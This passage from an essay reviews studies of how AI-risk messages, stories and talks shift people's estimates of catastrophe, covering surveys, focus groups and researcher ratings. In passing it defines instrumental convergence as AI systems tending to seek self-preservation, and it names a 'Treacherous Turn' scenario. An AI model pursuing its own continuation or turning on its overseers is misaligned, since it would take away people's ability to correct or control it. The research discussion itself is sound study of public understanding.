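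Readers' average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continue largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and a few answers crossing a boundary could move the median by 20 points. More than half of the readers didn't change their answer.

| Prior familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
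|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' answers may have changed most because they had the most to learn, or because they were the least able to spot a weak argument. The survey can't separate these explanations, and the fall in experts' answers comes from just two people. The survey had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of the two researchers was the speaker whose book was being discussed. Some people may have given higher answers because they knew what he thought.

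Counterarguments apparently reversed the effect in the first AI Impacts poll, but they did not at Harvard. One difference is that Soares could answer them. A reader of the AI Impacts results had suggested printing a reply beneath each counterargument, to test whether readers were reacting to its content or merely to its presence. The Harvard event was roughly a live version of that test, though with a much more willing audience.

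### Getting people to notice and to act

People can worry about AI without thinking about it often. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60 percent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet they rank AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the CAIS statement of May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides connected with chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and don't show whether people will stay interested.

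They also tested which messages might make people act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions, each asking them to pick the most and the least compelling of four messages. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent saw each message about three times, alongside different messages.

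Of the six themes, jobs did best, children came second, and existential risk did worst overall. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last for most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Forced choices like these rank messages but don't show whether any of them works. Suppose 10 percent of people would sign a petition without seeing a message, 20 percent after a message about jobs and 15 percent after one about extinction. The extinction message would lose to the jobs message but still increase the number of signatures by half. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than messages about existential risk, and "Bioterrorism" fits the weapons category. The results therefore count against abstract talk of extinction, but not against all messages about catastrophe.

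Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit they haven't tested whether these explanations apply to AI. A simpler possibility is that many respondents don't believe in the danger.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, seems to be a counterexample, because it was fictional and apocalyptic but still affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If this explanation is right, the film worked because real history had made its subject believable. That would support combining historical cases with stories, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, although one film can't establish that the combination works.

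### A real incident in place of a warning

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on tests in which people turned a dial while they listened to show how they felt about what they heard. At the end of July, Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

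In the next round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard of. Engagious reports that many were horrified, and that dangers which had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real. Participants also began to mention *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Hearing about a real incident can apparently make fiction more believable too, so listeners may draw conclusions from the incident that the facts don't support.

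Engagious gives no scores or participant numbers, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. For instance, the August version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanizing. These changes may be part of the reason the new version did better. Engagious was also looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and by its own account the opposing script was full of weak arguments.

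By contrast, participants already supported regulation in July, before anyone heard about Hugging Face. Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, they backed all six proposed measures, including compulsory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. An advocate who cared only about passing those measures might not need a catastrophic story. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that audits and liability rules that politicians adopt because of present harms could later help prevent larger ones. They concede that politicians might stop at something like an age limit for chatbots, which would do little to prevent catastrophe.

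Agreement with general statements about AI risk depends heavily on who answers. Several surveys have asked whether people agree with the CAIS statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of Americans agreed and 26 percent disagreed. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll of American voters in which 70 percent agreed, and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates in which about 40 percent did. In their own audience, 93 percent agreed before the talk, and the talk raised this to 96 percent. This increase was much smaller than the differences between the groups.

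### AI researchers as readers

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers, picked at random from authors at leading conferences, to rate eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers. They rated a series of essays by Jacob Steinhardt highest and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power lowest. They commonly complained that the material was too philosophical, too speculative or too focused on fear, and that it lacked empirical evidence.

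These ratings measured how much people liked, agreed with and learned from each piece, not whether it changed their minds. A reader of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* noted that Steinhardt doesn't explicitly claim that AI poses an existential risk, so there was little to disagree with. The same reader guessed that most researchers would enjoy his essays and then carry on as before.

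Field measured whether reading a text changed AI experts' minds. He randomly gave each expert one of four readings: a summary by Stuart Russell of the case for concern, an essay by Bill Joy about the dangers of several technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and no reading had a clearly greater effect than the others.

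Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. But the written comments show why a vivid scenario might fail with this audience. One participant complained that a reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to extending trends on a graph. Readers like these would probably prefer the overview's account of the flipped reward sign to "Treacherous Turn".

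Field suspects that experts are often sceptical because they are unfamiliar with AI safety research. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, and accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. The causation could also run the other way, if people who are already worried read the literature.

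### Concern without accuracy

None of these studies can show whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs, because nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe. If it were 5 percent and a vivid story added three percentage points to everyone's estimate, a reader who started at 2 percent would end up exactly right, but one who started at 10 percent would be off by eight points instead of five. Both would be more worried, but their average error would still be four points.

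A story would make readers more accurate in general only if it raised low estimates more than high ones, or raised estimates only when the danger was real. Vividness does neither, since a writer can describe an unlikely danger as vividly as a likely one. Ward's team acknowledges that vivid communication can go too far, and suggests that the television series *Chernobyl* may have done so for nuclear power.

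At Harvard, people with little prior familiarity became more confident in their estimates after about an hour, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the audience, people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that they had really changed their minds. But greater confidence isn't a sign of accuracy either, because a persuasive talk with a false conclusion would have the same effect.

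Researchers could study the accuracy of people's risk estimates indirectly by using dangers with known rates. For example, they could give people a vivid account of a plane crash and check whether their estimates of the risk of flying move towards the true figure or away from it. They could also test whether readers can tell a good argument from a bad one, as AI Impacts did with its argument about music.

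### Results that seem to conflict

Several of the findings look contradictory until one compares what the researchers measured and whom they asked:

| Apparent conflict | Why both results can be right |
|---|---|
| Existential headlines raised ratings of the danger for Hoes and Gilardi, but existential messages came last for Trippenbach and colleagues | People could rate every risk highly in one study and had to choose between messages in the other |
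| Estimates rose by about 6 points for Kestin and Soares, but by only 1.3 percent for AI Impacts | A willing audience spent an hour with a speaker, while members of the public read one short argument |
| AI researchers preferred some texts to others for Gates, but no text stood out for Field | Gates measured whether people liked a text, and Field measured whether it changed their beliefs |
| People who knew more about AI safety were more worried for Field, but gave lower estimates after the event for Kestin and Soares | The Harvard audience began with similar estimates at every level of familiarity, and newcomers then moved up the most |

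The results on authority are harder to reconcile. Warnings from company leaders didn't persuade conservatives in the July focus groups, and the argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts polls. Yet Field's AI experts found Russell's text the most convincing of the four. Perhaps people trust experts they regard as colleagues and are suspicious of executives who sell the product they warn about. The AI Impacts argument could also have done poorly because of the 5 percent figure it used, even if readers didn't distrust experts.

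### A test of the overview itself

The overview's own cases and stories would not be difficult to test. Researchers could divide participants into four equal groups and give each a different version of the chapter on organizational risks: one with both Challenger and the story "Weak Safety Culture", one with Challenger alone, one with the story alone, and one with neither.

If people's risk estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the researchers would need about 390 people in each half, or roughly 780 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Hoes and Gilardi recruited almost four times that total for each of their first two experiments.

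The researchers would also have to ask what readers had understood, since Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the stories to improve understanding. A reader who understood "Weak Safety Culture" should be able to name a change that would have interrupted the plot, such as giving the risk officer the power to delay a release. A follow-up a month later could show whether readers still remembered what caused the disaster or only the disaster itself.

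A fifth version could give the fuller history of Challenger, including the flight targets and the promises to customers. If it persuaded readers just as well, authors would have no reason to keep using the simpler account.
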